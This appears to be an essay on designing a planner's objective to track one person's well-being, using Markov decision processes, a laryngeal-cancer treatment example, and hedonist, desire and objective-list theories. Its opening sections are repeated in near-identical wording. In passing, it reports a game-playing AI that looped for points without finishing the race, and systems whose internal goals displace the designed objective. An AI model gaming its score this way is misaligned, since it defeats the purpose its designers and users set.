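# Aligning an AI planner's objective with one person's well-being

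## What a planner for one person is asked to do

A planner is a program that predicts the results of possible courses of action and picks the one that scores highest. Some planners act for a single person, for instance by choosing a patient's treatment. The score should then track how well that patient's life goes, so someone has to define a numerical measure of this before the program can start. Because the planner chooses only by the score, a better search can't correct for a wrong measure.

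*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) splits the problem of aligning AI systems with people into a technical part, how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to encode. Gabriel argues that the two affect each other, because a method that maximises a total over time suits some views of what matters better than others. A planner is such a method, and it can easily accommodate the idea that more of a good thing is better. It is harder to build in the idea that a person needs only enough of something, or that certain things must never happen to them.

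### How the planner works

The usual framework is the Markov decision process. In the textbook section *12.5 Decision Processes*, it has four parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward, the number the designer assigns to taking an action in a state and ending up in the next one. In the textbook's example, Sam is either healthy or sick and decides each weekend whether to party or relax.

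| Sam's state | Action | Reward | Chance of being healthy next weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Relax | 7 | 0.95 |
| Healthy | Party | 10 | 0.7 |
| Sick | Relax | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sick | Party | 2 | 0.1 |

Partying always brings Sam more reward on the weekend itself, but it makes illness more likely, and sick weekends bring little reward. A policy assigns an action to every state, so with two states and two actions, Sam has four policies to choose from.

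To compare policies the planner has to boil a stream of rewards down to one number. In the slides for the same textbook, *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.3* (2023), Poole and Mackworth give the discounted sum. Since the rewards depend partly on chance, the planner takes the average over everything that might happen, each possibility weighted by its probability. The expected discounted reward of a policy π is

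V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + … ]

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ at the second and so on, E means the average over chances, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If γ is 0.8, a reward of 10 next weekend counts as 8 now, and the same reward a weekend later counts as 6.4.

The planner can find the best policy by working backwards from the last weekend. With one weekend left, Sam should party in either state, for a reward of 10 if healthy and 2 if sick. With two weekends left, a healthy Sam can expect 7 + 0.8 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2) = 14.68 by relaxing and 16.08 by partying. A sick Sam can expect 4.8 by relaxing and 4.24 by partying, so relaxing is now the better choice when sick. Repeating this step until the values stop changing gives 35.71 for being healthy and 23.81 for being sick, and the best policy is to party when healthy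 and relax when sick.

Changing γ changes what Sam should do, even if Sam's odds of illness and enjoyment of a given weekend stay the same. When γ is 0, the future counts for nothing, and the best policy is to party even when sick. When γ is 0.99, the best policy is to relax every weekend, healthy or not.

Discounting also assumes that the person's preferences over sequences of outcomes fit a discounted sum. *12.5 Decision Processes* lists conditions under which they do. Among them, the person's ranking of what happens in the first two periods must not depend on what comes later, and two sequences that start with the same outcome must be ranked as their remainders would be if they started today. The textbook calls these assumptions "quite strong", since they rule out goods that are worth more, or less, in combination. For example, a week's rest is worth more after a year of hard work than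 after a month off. A designer who notices such a dependence can often handle it by adding the year of work to the description of the state.

*From mechanistic models to artificial intelligence* (Karampelesis, Denazis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formalism to adjusting the dose of a breast cancer drug for older patients. Its model has eight states (fit or frail, good or bad recent test, full or reduced dose) and two actions, giving the full dose or the reduced one. The reward for each three-month period is in quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a year in good health. The discount factor γ is about 0.992 per period, which discounts future reward by roughly 3% a year. The resulting policy keeps fit patients on their current dose until they show signs of frailty and alternates frail patients between the two doses. It beat fixed dosing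 in simulation, but the 500 patients were synthetic and fell ill according to rules the researchers had written. The result therefore shows that the method can be computed, but provides very little evidence about real patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, a proof-of-concept trial, uses the same formalism to recommend diabetes treatment, with a cumulative reward that represents clinical outcome.

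### From well-being to plan

It is tempting to speak of "what the planner is for" as if it were one thing. There are four:

- the person's well-being, which is how well their life goes for them;
- the utility, a number for each whole outcome, meant to represent that well-being;
- the reward, which the designer writes for each state or step and the planner adds up;
- the plan that results.

A designer who translates well-being into utility can measure the wrong thing. Gabriel separates several targets that people often lump together under "alignment": a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if informed and rational, and what is in fact good for them. These targets can differ, because people choose things that harm them out of addiction or ignorance, and people who have had little all their lives may want little. A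 utility based on such choices doesn't measure well-being, even if it represents the choices accurately.

The reward given to a planner can leave out part of what matters to the person. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about a number of attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The paper proves that if the machine's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because lowering it frees resources for the attributes in the objective. How far this result applies to a given planner depends on how much the planner can trade away. A program that chooses between two treatments has far less scope to do damage than one that runs a person's whole day.

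The step from reward to plan can also fail. The transition probabilities may be wrong, so that the planner maximises the right total but with a wrong model of the world. The search may stop too early. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) describes another failure, in systems that learn, where goals that arise inside a system steer it in place of the objective its designers wrote.

Telling these errors apart matters because they need different repairs. A planner needs both accurate survival statistics and a reward that includes what the patient cares about, and improving one does not make up for errors in the other.

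Errors in reward values can be hard to see by inspection. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward and a discount factor together rank every possible gamble over futures, including gambles the designer never thought about. In its driving example, a safe trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Each number looks sensible, but together they rank a trip with a one in ten chance of a crash above staying parked, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Most people would rather stay parked, so for them the reward is wrong even though it puts the three outcomes in the right order.

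### The standard to meet

A planner is aligned with a person's well-being if the plan it ranks first is best for that person, given what one can know at the time.

The final clause is needed because the option that is best in fact can be a reckless choice. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) discusses a well-known example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and a choice of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition without curing it. One of B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose a cure scores 1, relief 0.95 and death 0. Then A has an expected score close to 0.95, while B and C have expected scores of 0.5 each. Even if B happens to be the cure, and so is best in fact, it would be reckless for Jill to prescribe it.

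Some philosophers disagree. Mason reports that Fred Feldman accepts that the right drug was the one that would in fact have cured the patient, and she grants that the example alone does not refute him. She also declines to rest her own case on the claim that a moral theory must guide action. But a design standard is more modest than a theory of moral rightness, and here the need to guide action seems to me essentially sufficient. No program could meet a standard that required it to guess that B was the cure.

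## What a planner for one person is asked to do

A planner is a program that predicts the results of possible courses of action and picks the one that scores highest. Some planners act for a single person, for instance by choosing a patient's treatment. The score should then reflect how well the patient's life goes, and someone has to decide how to measure that as a number before the program can start. The planner compares plans only by this number, so if the number is wrong, improving the search will only help it find a wrong plan faster.

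*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) splits the wider problem of aligning AI systems with people into a technical part, how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to encode. Gabriel argues that the two affect each other, because a method that maximises a total over time suits some values better than others. A planner is such a method, so it easily accommodates the idea that more of a good thing is better. The ideas that a person needs only enough of something, or that certain things must never happen to them, are harder to build in.

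### How the planner works

The usual model is the Markov decision process. The textbook section *12.5 Decision Processes* gives it four parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition probability for each way an action can lead from one state to another, and a reward, the number the designer assigns to taking an action in one state and ending up in the next. In the textbook's example, Sam is either healthy or sick and decides each weekend whether to party or relax.

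| Sam's state | Action | Reward | Chance of being healthy next weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Relax | 7 | 0.95 |
| Healthy | Party | 10 | 0.7 |
| Sick | Relax | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sick | Party | 2 | 0.1 |

Partying always gives Sam a higher reward that weekend, but it makes illness more likely, and weekends when Sam is sick have low rewards. A policy assigns an action to every state. With two states and two actions, Sam has four policies to choose from.

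To compare policies the planner has to boil a stream of rewards down to one number. In the slides for the same textbook, *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.3* (2023), Poole and Mackworth give the discounted sum. Since the rewards depend partly on chance, the planner averages over everything that might happen, weighting each possibility by its probability. The expected discounted reward of a policy π is

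V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + … ]

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ at the second and so on, E means the average over chances, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, usually a number from 0 to just under 1. If γ is 0.8, a reward of 10 next weekend counts as 8 now, and the same reward a weekend later counts as 6.4.

The planner can find the best policy by working backwards from the last weekend. With one weekend left, Sam should party in either state, which is worth 10 if healthy and 2 if sick. With two weekends left, a healthy Sam can expect 7 + 0.8 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2) = 14.68 by relaxing and 16.08 by partying. A sick Sam can expect 4.8 by relaxing and 4.24 by partying, so relaxing is now the better choice when sick. Repeating this step until the values stop changing gives 35.71 for being healthy and 23.81 for being sick, with a policy of partying when healthy and relaxing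 when sick.

Changing γ changes what Sam should do, even if Sam's odds of illness and enjoyment of a given weekend stay the same. When γ is 0, the future counts for nothing, and the best policy is to party even when sick. When γ is 0.99, the best policy is to relax every weekend, healthy or not.

Discounting also assumes that the person's preferences meet certain conditions. For example, how they rank what happens in the first two periods must not depend on what comes later, and if two sequences start the same way, they must rank the remainders as they would if the remainders started today. *12.5 Decision Processes* calls these "quite strong assumptions", since they rule out goods that are worth more, or less, in combination. A week's rest, for instance, is worth more after a year of hard work than after a month off. A designer who notices this problem can often fix it by adding the year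 of work to the description of the state.

*From mechanistic models to artificial intelligence* (Karampelesis, Denazis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to medicine, adjusting the dose of a breast cancer drug for older patients. The model has eight states (fit or frail, good or bad recent test, full or reduced dose) and two actions, the full dose and the reduced one. The reward for each three-month period is in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health, and γ is about 0.992 per period, a discount of roughly 3% a year. The resulting policy keeps fit patients on their current dose until they show signs of frailty and alternates frail patients between doses. It beat fixed dosing in a simulation of 500 synthetic patients, but the researchers had written the rules by which those patients fell ill, so the result shows little more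 than that the calculation can be done. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, a proof-of-concept trial, used the same formalism to recommend treatment, with a cumulative reward representing clinical outcome.

### From well-being to plan

The planner's "goal" involves four separate things: the person's well-being, the utility, the reward and the plan. Well-being is how well the person's life goes for them. The utility is a number for each whole outcome, meant to represent that well-being. The reward is what the designer writes for each state or step, and what the planner adds up.

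A designer who translates well-being into a utility can measure the wrong thing. Gabriel separates several targets that people often lump together: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if informed and rational, and what is in fact good for them. These targets differ because people choose things that harm them out of addiction or ignorance, and people who have had little all their lives may want little. Even a utility that records such choices accurately does not measure well-being.

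A planner's reward can leave out things that matter to the person's utility. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The paper proves that if the machine's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because giving those up frees resources for the attributes in the objective. How far this result applies to a given planner depends on how much the planner can trade away. A program that chooses between two treatments has far less room to do damage than one that runs a person's whole day.

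Errors can also arise in the step from reward to plan. The transition probabilities may be wrong, so that the planner maximises the right total using an inaccurate model of the world. The search may stop too early. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) describes another failure, in which a system's internal goals come to steer it in place of the objective its designers wrote.

Telling these errors apart matters because they need different fixes. Better survival statistics, for example, will not correct a reward that omits something the patient cares about.

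Some errors are also hard to spot by reading the reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, point out that a reward and a discount factor together rank every possible gamble over futures, including gambles the designer never thought about. In their driving example, a safe trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Each number looks sensible, but together they rank a trip with a one in ten chance of a crash above staying parked, because the trip's expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. For anyone who would rather stay parked, the reward is wrong, even though it puts the three outcomes in the right order.

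### The standard to meet

A planner is aligned with a person's well-being if the plan it ranks first is the best one for that person, given what one can know at the time.

In the final clause, "best" means best given the planner's evidence, rather than best in fact. A well-known case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, which Mason (2013) discusses in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, supports this reading. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition without curing it. One of B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose a cure scores 1, relief 0.95 and death 0. Then A has an expected score close to 0.95, while B and C have expected scores of 0.5 each. Even if B is the cure, and therefore best in fact, it would be reckless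 for Jill to prescribe it.

Some philosophers, including Fred Feldman, hold that the right drug is the one that would actually have been best. Mason grants that the example alone does not refute him, and she does not base her own case on the claim that a moral theory has to guide action. But a design standard is less ambitious than a theory of moral rightness, and no program could meet a standard that required it to pick drug B by guessing.

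"What one can know" means what it is reasonable to believe, which may differ from what the planner's model contains. Mason favours reasonable beliefs and probability estimates over the ones an agent actually has, since actual beliefs may be crazy. Likewise, a planner that maximises perfectly on a bad table of survival rates is not aligned, though one that picks the best plan may well be, even if the patient dies through bad luck. Mason adds that the best choice under uncertainty may not always have the highest expected utility, and that a rule that guards against the worst outcome may sometimes be more fitting. The definition therefore refers to the best plan and leaves open whether that is the plan with the highest expected utility.

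A planner that thinks before it acts only needs an objective that ranks the person's best plan first, as long as that plan is available. If the patient refuses the operation, the planner also needs the second-best plan to be ranked correctly. Muslimani and colleagues prefer to measure how far the reward preserves the person's whole ranking, which suits systems that learn by trial and error and so spend time on plans that are not the best.

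The definition is also deliberately narrow. Gabriel observes that stealing may be in a person's interest even when they have no right to steal. A planner could be perfectly aligned with one person's well-being and still treat everyone else terribly.

### Why one person is easier, and what stays hard

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call the case of one human and one AI system "single/single delegation". Unlike a planner that serves many people, a planner for one person does not have to weigh one person's good against another's, and its designers do not have to decide whose good counts.

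Planning for one person also makes the mathematics simpler. Muslimani and colleagues show that multiplying every expected return by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. So it makes no difference whether full health scores 1 or 100. If the planner has two patients, Ann and Ben, the choice of scale does matter, because adding their scores requires deciding how many points on Ann's scale equal one on Ben's.

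Planning for one person is still difficult. The planner has to learn what the person prefers, which researchers model as an "assistance game" between human and machine. *TASRA* (2023) notes that the simplest form of this model does not address the possibility that the technology itself changes the person's preferences. Asking the person directly is not always enough because, as *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) acknowledges, people cannot always evaluate what a goal will do for their own long-term well-being. Well-being is also hard to optimise even once it has been defined. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* lists some reasons: short-term and long-term well-being often conflict, people forecast their own well-being badly, and they adapt, so an improvement can wear off.

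Planning for one person avoids the question of fairness between people, but somebody still has to trade off the many goods in that person's life.

### The voice case

A patient has cancer of the larynx, the part of the throat that holds the vocal cords. Surgery would remove the larynx, leaving the patient unable to speak normally. Radiation would preserve normal speech but give the patient a lower chance of survival.

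| Plan | Chance of surviving | If the patient survives | Otherwise | Expected years alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.6 | Ten years without normal speech | Death at once | 6 |
| Radiation | 0.4 | Ten years with normal speech | Death at once | 4 |

The numbers are survival figures from McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981), simplified to make the arithmetic easy to check. They do not reflect current medicine. *Voice and swallowing outcomes of an organ-preservation trial for advanced laryngeal cancer* (Fung, Lyden and colleagues) reports that combinations of chemotherapy and radiation that preserve the larynx now have cure rates similar to those of removing it.

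The planner has four states: awaiting treatment, alive with speech, alive without speech, and dead. Death is a stopping state, which no action can leave and which earns no reward. The only real decision is which treatment to choose. Suppose the designer sets a reward of 1 for each year alive, regardless of the patient's speech, and no discount, which is safe when the process is certain to end. Survivors live ten years under either treatment, so surgery scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 and radiation scores 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the planner picks surgery. Discounting would reduce both scores by the same proportion, so the planner would still pick surgery.

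Whether surgery is the aligned choice depends on how much this patient values normal speech relative to survival, which the reward leaves out. For someone who wants above all to go on living, surgery is probably best, and the crude reward ranks the right plan first. For someone who values ten years without normal speech much less than ten years with it, radiation may be best. In that case the planner ranks the wrong plan first because its reward is wrong, even though its probabilities and addition are correct.

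### The designer's decisions, in order

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure for non-experts. The designer lists the objectives and asks why each one matters until the answers reach something basic (for example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time). The designer then finds measurable stand-ins for the basic objectives and chooses which to reward, dropping those whose causes the reward already covers. To set the weights, the designer asks someone to choose between pairs of made-up outcomes, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights.

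That is a sensible order of work, but it takes the person's preferences as the thing to match. A planner for well-being needs a decision before that point and several after it:

1. Decide what makes this person's life go well: how it feels, whether they get what they want, or something else.
2. Attach a utility to each whole outcome, in a way that also makes sense for gambles between outcomes.
3. Write the reward for each year or step, and choose the discount factor.
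4. Look for what the reward leaves out, as the count of years leaves out speech.
5. Find out how this particular person weighs health against those other things.
6. Settle what the planner does when the person refuses its plan.
7. Settle which wants count if the person's wants are going to change, perhaps because of the plan itself.
8. Test the objective before anyone relies on it.

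## Choosing an account of what is good for the person

Some things help a person without being part of their well-being. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes what is good for someone in itself from things like wealth, which are good only as a means to something else. This matters to a designer because a planner that maximises a mere means will keep pursuing it after it has stopped doing the person any good.

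Most philosophers follow Derek Parfit in sorting theories of well-being into three types. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes his description of hedonistic theories, which hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire-fulfilment theories hold that it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires, and objective list theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Considered preference is a version of the desire theory, but it changes the designer's job enough to need separate treatment.

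In the voice case, surgery gives 6 expected years without normal speech, and radiation gives 4 with it. Suppose we can add up the value of the years, and a year without normal speech is worth some fraction of a year with it. Surgery is then better if the fraction is above two-thirds, since 6 × 2/3 = 4. The theories differ on what this fraction measures, so the same patient's fraction can be above two-thirds under one theory and below it under another.

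### Pleasure and the absence of suffering

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry explains the view's appeal by pointing out that it's hard to see how anything could benefit a person except insofar as they enjoy it. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity, which is convenient for a planner because the designer would only need to have the person report how they feel at regular intervals, score each report, and let the planner add up the scores. Some scores must be negative, because a life of terrible agony is worse for the person than no life at all.

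A hedonist planner picks surgery if an average year without speech contains more than two-thirds as much net pleasure as a year with it. The patient's present attachment to their voice counts only through its effect on how they will feel. If they would adapt and be 90% as cheerful as before, surgery scores 5.4 and radiation 4, even if the idea of surgery horrifies them today.

One objection is that enough small pleasures could outweigh great ones. The encyclopedia describes a choice between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as you like. If pleasure simply adds up, a long enough oyster life must be better. John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures are higher in kind, as people who have known both sorts can confirm. But if a pleasure is better because it is nobler, pleasantness no longer seems to be the only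 thing that matters.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is a stronger objection to the view that only experiences matter to well-being. The machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as those of having close friends or writing a great novel, while you lay in a tank for the rest of your life. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to have friends and write novels, not just experience doing so. Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* advises designers to be wary of any target that gives high scores to lives of simulated experience or direct brain stimulation.

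Hedonists can reply that people refuse the experience machine for other reasons, such as distrust of the machine or duties to those outside it, and that people come to value real friendship for itself because it is usually such a reliable source of pleasure. These replies may rescue hedonism as a theory, but they are much less reassuring about the planner, since someone who would refuse the machine has good reason to refuse a planner that would plug them in.

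### Getting what one wants

Desire theorists hold that what is good for us is getting what we want, and that stronger desires count for more. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, explains that on the standard view a desire is fulfilled if the thing wanted actually happens, whatever the person feels about it. This gives desire theorists an easy answer to the experience machine, because someone who wants real friends doesn't get them there.

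The best argument for the desire theory comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, who thinks what is good for a person must be something they would find attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. Heathwood agrees that it is hard to believe we can benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her. The economist John Harsanyi made a person's own wants and preferences the ultimate criterion of what is good for them. The theory can also explain why friendship and knowledge look like universal goods, since almost everyone wants them.

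A planner built on this theory has to measure what the patient wants for its own sake, and how much. Heathwood gives the example of someone who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing. If she cancels the trip, the snow does her no good. A patient may want to avoid surgery only because they think they could never hold a conversation again. Many people learn to speak in another way after losing the larynx, so the planner should give much more weight to conversation than to keeping the larynx. But another patient may want to keep their own voice for its own sake. For that patient, radiation can be the better plan even if they would be 90% as cheerful without speech.

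The designer also has to decide whether to add up fulfilled desires or to ask which whole life the person would most like to lead. Heathwood notes that the two can give different answers, because someone may prefer a life in which fewer of their desires are fulfilled. If the whole-life version is right, a score added up year by year may miss what the person cares about. The same choice arises with surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. The encyclopedia treats psychologists who equate well-being with contentment as hedonists of a kind, but a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that life-satisfaction theories are desire theories about one's life as a whole. A designer who uses such a survey should therefore not assume that it measures pleasure.

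People also want things that are bad for them. Heathwood imagines craving a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He argues that eating the pie is good in itself but bad overall, because it frustrates many later desires, such as the desire not to feel sick. A planner that looks far enough ahead would also calculate that eating the pie is bad overall by adding up the consequences.

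Pointless desires are harder to deal with. John Rawls described a talented man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. Some desire theorists accept that counting grass is good for him. They can add that a desire may be morally or aesthetically objectionable without being bad for the person who has it.

Self-sacrifice seems to me the most serious difficulty for a medical planner. A patient may dread living without a voice after surgery but still want the operation because it gives his young daughter the best chance of keeping her father. Surgery gives him what he wants most, yet he seems to be giving up some of his own good for hers. Desire theorists can respond by counting only self-regarding desires, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call "welfare preferences". But the father's wish to watch his daughter grow up is partly about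 her and partly about himself, and the planner has no rule for dividing it.

### Considered preference

Many desire theorists deal with ignorance by counting only what the person would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. If Heathwood knew what the pie would do to him, he would probably stop wanting it. A planner using this account would measure what the patient would choose after learning facts such as how people live without a larynx. This could favour either treatment, since some patients overestimate how bad the loss would be and others have never thought about it.

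Idealising the patient can go too far, however. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving it to him now, with his untrained palate, would not benefit him. In the voice case, suppose that enough reflection would turn a talkative patient into someone who loves solitude and silence. The actual patient would still lose a great deal by surgery, even though the idealised one would lose little.

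A common fix is to ask what the ideal self would want for the actual self. Heathwood objects that the ideal self might despise the actual one and wish it ill. If we require the ideal self to want only what is good for the actual self, the theory becomes circular, because it then explains what is good for someone in terms of what is good for them.

The designer also has to idealise the person's preferences, which Gabriel describes as putting a corrective filter over the preferences we observe. The result no longer comes from observation alone, because the designer chooses which facts to include and how long the imagined patient gets to reflect. The filter also doesn't remove every harmful aim. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harming oneself.

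The best reply is to inform the real patient instead of simulating an ideal one, which is possible only if the patient is conscious. The planner can present the survival figures, arrange a conversation with someone who has had the operation, and then ask again. The patient will recognise the resulting preference as their own. They still can't fully know what life without speech is like, but the designer has much less to invent.

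### A list of goods

Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for a person even if that person neither wants nor enjoys them. Butlin's summary of a typical list includes pleasure, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, and goods of accomplishment such as knowledge and achievement. Gabriel's examples are closer to the concerns of public policy: health, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth.

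Lists of what is good for a person are most convincing when that person's wants are an unreliable guide. A planner with such a list can identify that someone lacks friends even if, because of long isolation, they don't want any. Gabriel also thinks that disagreement about the core of well-being is fairly narrow, and that measures built on people's basic capabilities have gained some acceptance across cultures.

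The planner would score each item on the list and combine the scores, so the weights matter a lot. Suppose the list has only health, relationships and achievement, and that losing normal speech halves the scores for the last two without affecting health.

| Designer | Weight on health | Weight on relationships | Weight on achievement | Value of a year without speech | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
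| First | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 4 |

The two designers agree about what is good for people and about what surgery does, but their planners recommend different treatments.

So it matters who writes the list, and T. M. Scanlon doubted that anyone could write it properly. According to the encyclopedia, he thought a theory of well-being would have to explain how to compare success in one's aims with personal relationships, and that such a theory was unlikely because the answer depends so much on context. The encyclopedia's reply is that people make these comparisons all the time, for example when they consider a well-paid job far from their friends. That is true, but each person's ability to weigh the goods in their own life doesn't give a designer weights for everyone.

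Another objection to objective-list theories, raised in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), is that they seem to allow something to improve your life even if you have no interest in it. A list theorist can insist that friendship is good even for a contented recluse, or can put enjoyment and autonomy on the list and let the person set the weights. The second option seems clearly better for a planner. But then the person's preferences determine the answer in the voice case, and the list only identifies which goods the person should consider.

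Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, prefer not to choose between the theories. They argue that AI systems should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, and they describe flourishing as including physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. They add a fourth family of theories, perfectionism, according to which a good life develops human capacities such as courage and practical wisdom. They see these goods as reinforcing one another, since virtue helps people achieve meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and then happiness.

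That is a plausible account of how lives often go well. It is less useful when the goods conflict, as they do in the voice case, because the planner still needs a rule for how much of one to give up for another. Laukkonen and colleagues also warn against treating well-being as a single quantity to maximise, which is what a planner does. They want users to choose the goals themselves, partly to avoid paternalism.

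### Where health stands

According to hedonism, health is good only as a means. Illness is bad because it hurts, frightens people or shortens a pleasant life, and an abnormality that never has any effect isn't bad. On a desire theory, health is good in itself only for those who want it for its own sake. Most people presumably want it largely for what it lets them do, and they may see this more clearly if they consider their preferences carefully.

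Gabriel's objective list of what makes up well-being includes health, but Butlin's, perhaps surprisingly, does not. According to the encyclopedia, health may be part of well-being but can't plausibly be all of it.

A reward that measures only health is therefore a proxy for well-being on nearly every account. If health is only a means, the designer must check that improving it still brings the pleasure or activities that made it worth having. If health is also good in itself, the designer must avoid counting it twice, which would happen if the reward scored a patient's mobility as health and then scored the walks it makes possible at their full value.

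### What to aim the planner at

Nobody can observe well-being directly, so a theory of well-being isn't enough to tell the planner what to follow. Gabriel's six targets, counting moral values, can give different answers in the same case. For example, a retired teacher with cancer of the larynx might tell the planner to choose whichever of two treatments has the better survival rate, wrongly assuming that neither will affect his speech.

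| Target | What the planner follows | Result in the teacher's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he says | Surgery, which has the higher survival rate |
| Intentions | What he means | Radiation, if he means the best treatment that keeps his voice |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows he prefers | Unclear, since he has never faced such a choice |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if rational and informed | Whatever he would choose once he understood both treatments |
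| Interests | What is best for him, objectively speaking | Depends on the theory of well-being |
| Values | What the planner morally ought to do, as he or society defines it | Neither treatment without his consent |

Instructions are the easiest target to follow, but also the easiest to get wrong, because a planner can take them too literally. Gabriel mentions an AI system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following the person's intentions prevents this, but an intention can be based on a mistake, as the teacher's is. Revealed preferences use data the planner can collect, but it is difficult to infer what people want from their behaviour. Behaviour also provides little evidence about what they want in situations they rarely meet, which Gabriel notes include emergencies.

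A desire theorist would object that the table should not separate informed preferences from interests, since they are the same thing on an informed-desire theory. Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, because moral principles can combine a person's directions with limits on what an AI system may do. Most of his reasons concern justice, animals and future people, so they have less force for a planner with a single patient. Such a planner would still need the patient's consent, and that requirement is hard to express as an amount of well-being.

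Butlin proposes judging a target by deriving a measure from some set of the person's values and imagining a life that scores highly on it. If that life would not be good for the person, the target is a bad one. The number of years lived fails this test because a very long life can be miserable. Butlin suggests using a list of objective goods to judge whether the imagined life is good, which a designer can do without believing that the list is the final truth about well-being.

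He applies the criterion to human reward functions, by which he means our innate dispositions to treat things such as food, company, injury and illness as good or bad when we learn what to value. A life high in this reward might be quite good. It would include plenty to eat and little physical suffering, and if only real friendships bring high social reward, it would include those too. It might even include knowledge, since some psychologists and computer scientists think learning is itself rewarding.

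But Butlin finds stronger reasons for pessimism. If the reward signal comes from inside the brain, direct stimulation could produce a high-reward life without any of these goods. People also seem to have several learning systems, which may use different reward functions, so there may be no single function for the planner to find.

### Whether one person's preferences are enough

AI alignment researchers mostly use preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and concludes that 79% don't define values and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. These figures are rough. The team found the papers by following citations to four well-known works, three of which are about training on human preferences or feedback, so preferences were likely to dominate. The team's readers also agreed only about 75% of the time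 on whether a paper defined values, and 51% of the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing.

Smart and colleagues want researchers to replace this economic picture with one drawn from anthropology and other social sciences, in which values get their meaning from particular situations and cultures. For the voice case, this would mean finding out how speech matters in the patient's life, which may be very different for a preacher and for someone who works alone. That would help the designer ask better questions, but it doesn't provide a method for turning the answers into a ranking of treatments.

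Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the more detailed case against defining a person's good by their preferences, and apply it to a single user. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what someone cares about. Preferences also depend on context and can change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences come in layers, from passing wants to long-term commitments, and that it is unclear which layer should have authority.

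For a planner, the most important objection to defining a person's good by their preferences is that preferences may be incomplete. Suppose a patient can't decide between surgery and radiation, and the chance of surviving surgery then rises from 60% to 61%. If the patient had considered the two treatments exactly equal, the extra percentage point should make them choose surgery. Many people would still be undecided. A planner that gives each treatment one number can't represent this, because the numbers must either be equal or rank one treatment above the other.

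A defender of preferences can reply that the patient has a preference but hasn't discovered it yet. I don't think the example alone can settle this. Either way, a planner that confidently reports one option as best goes beyond what the patient knows.

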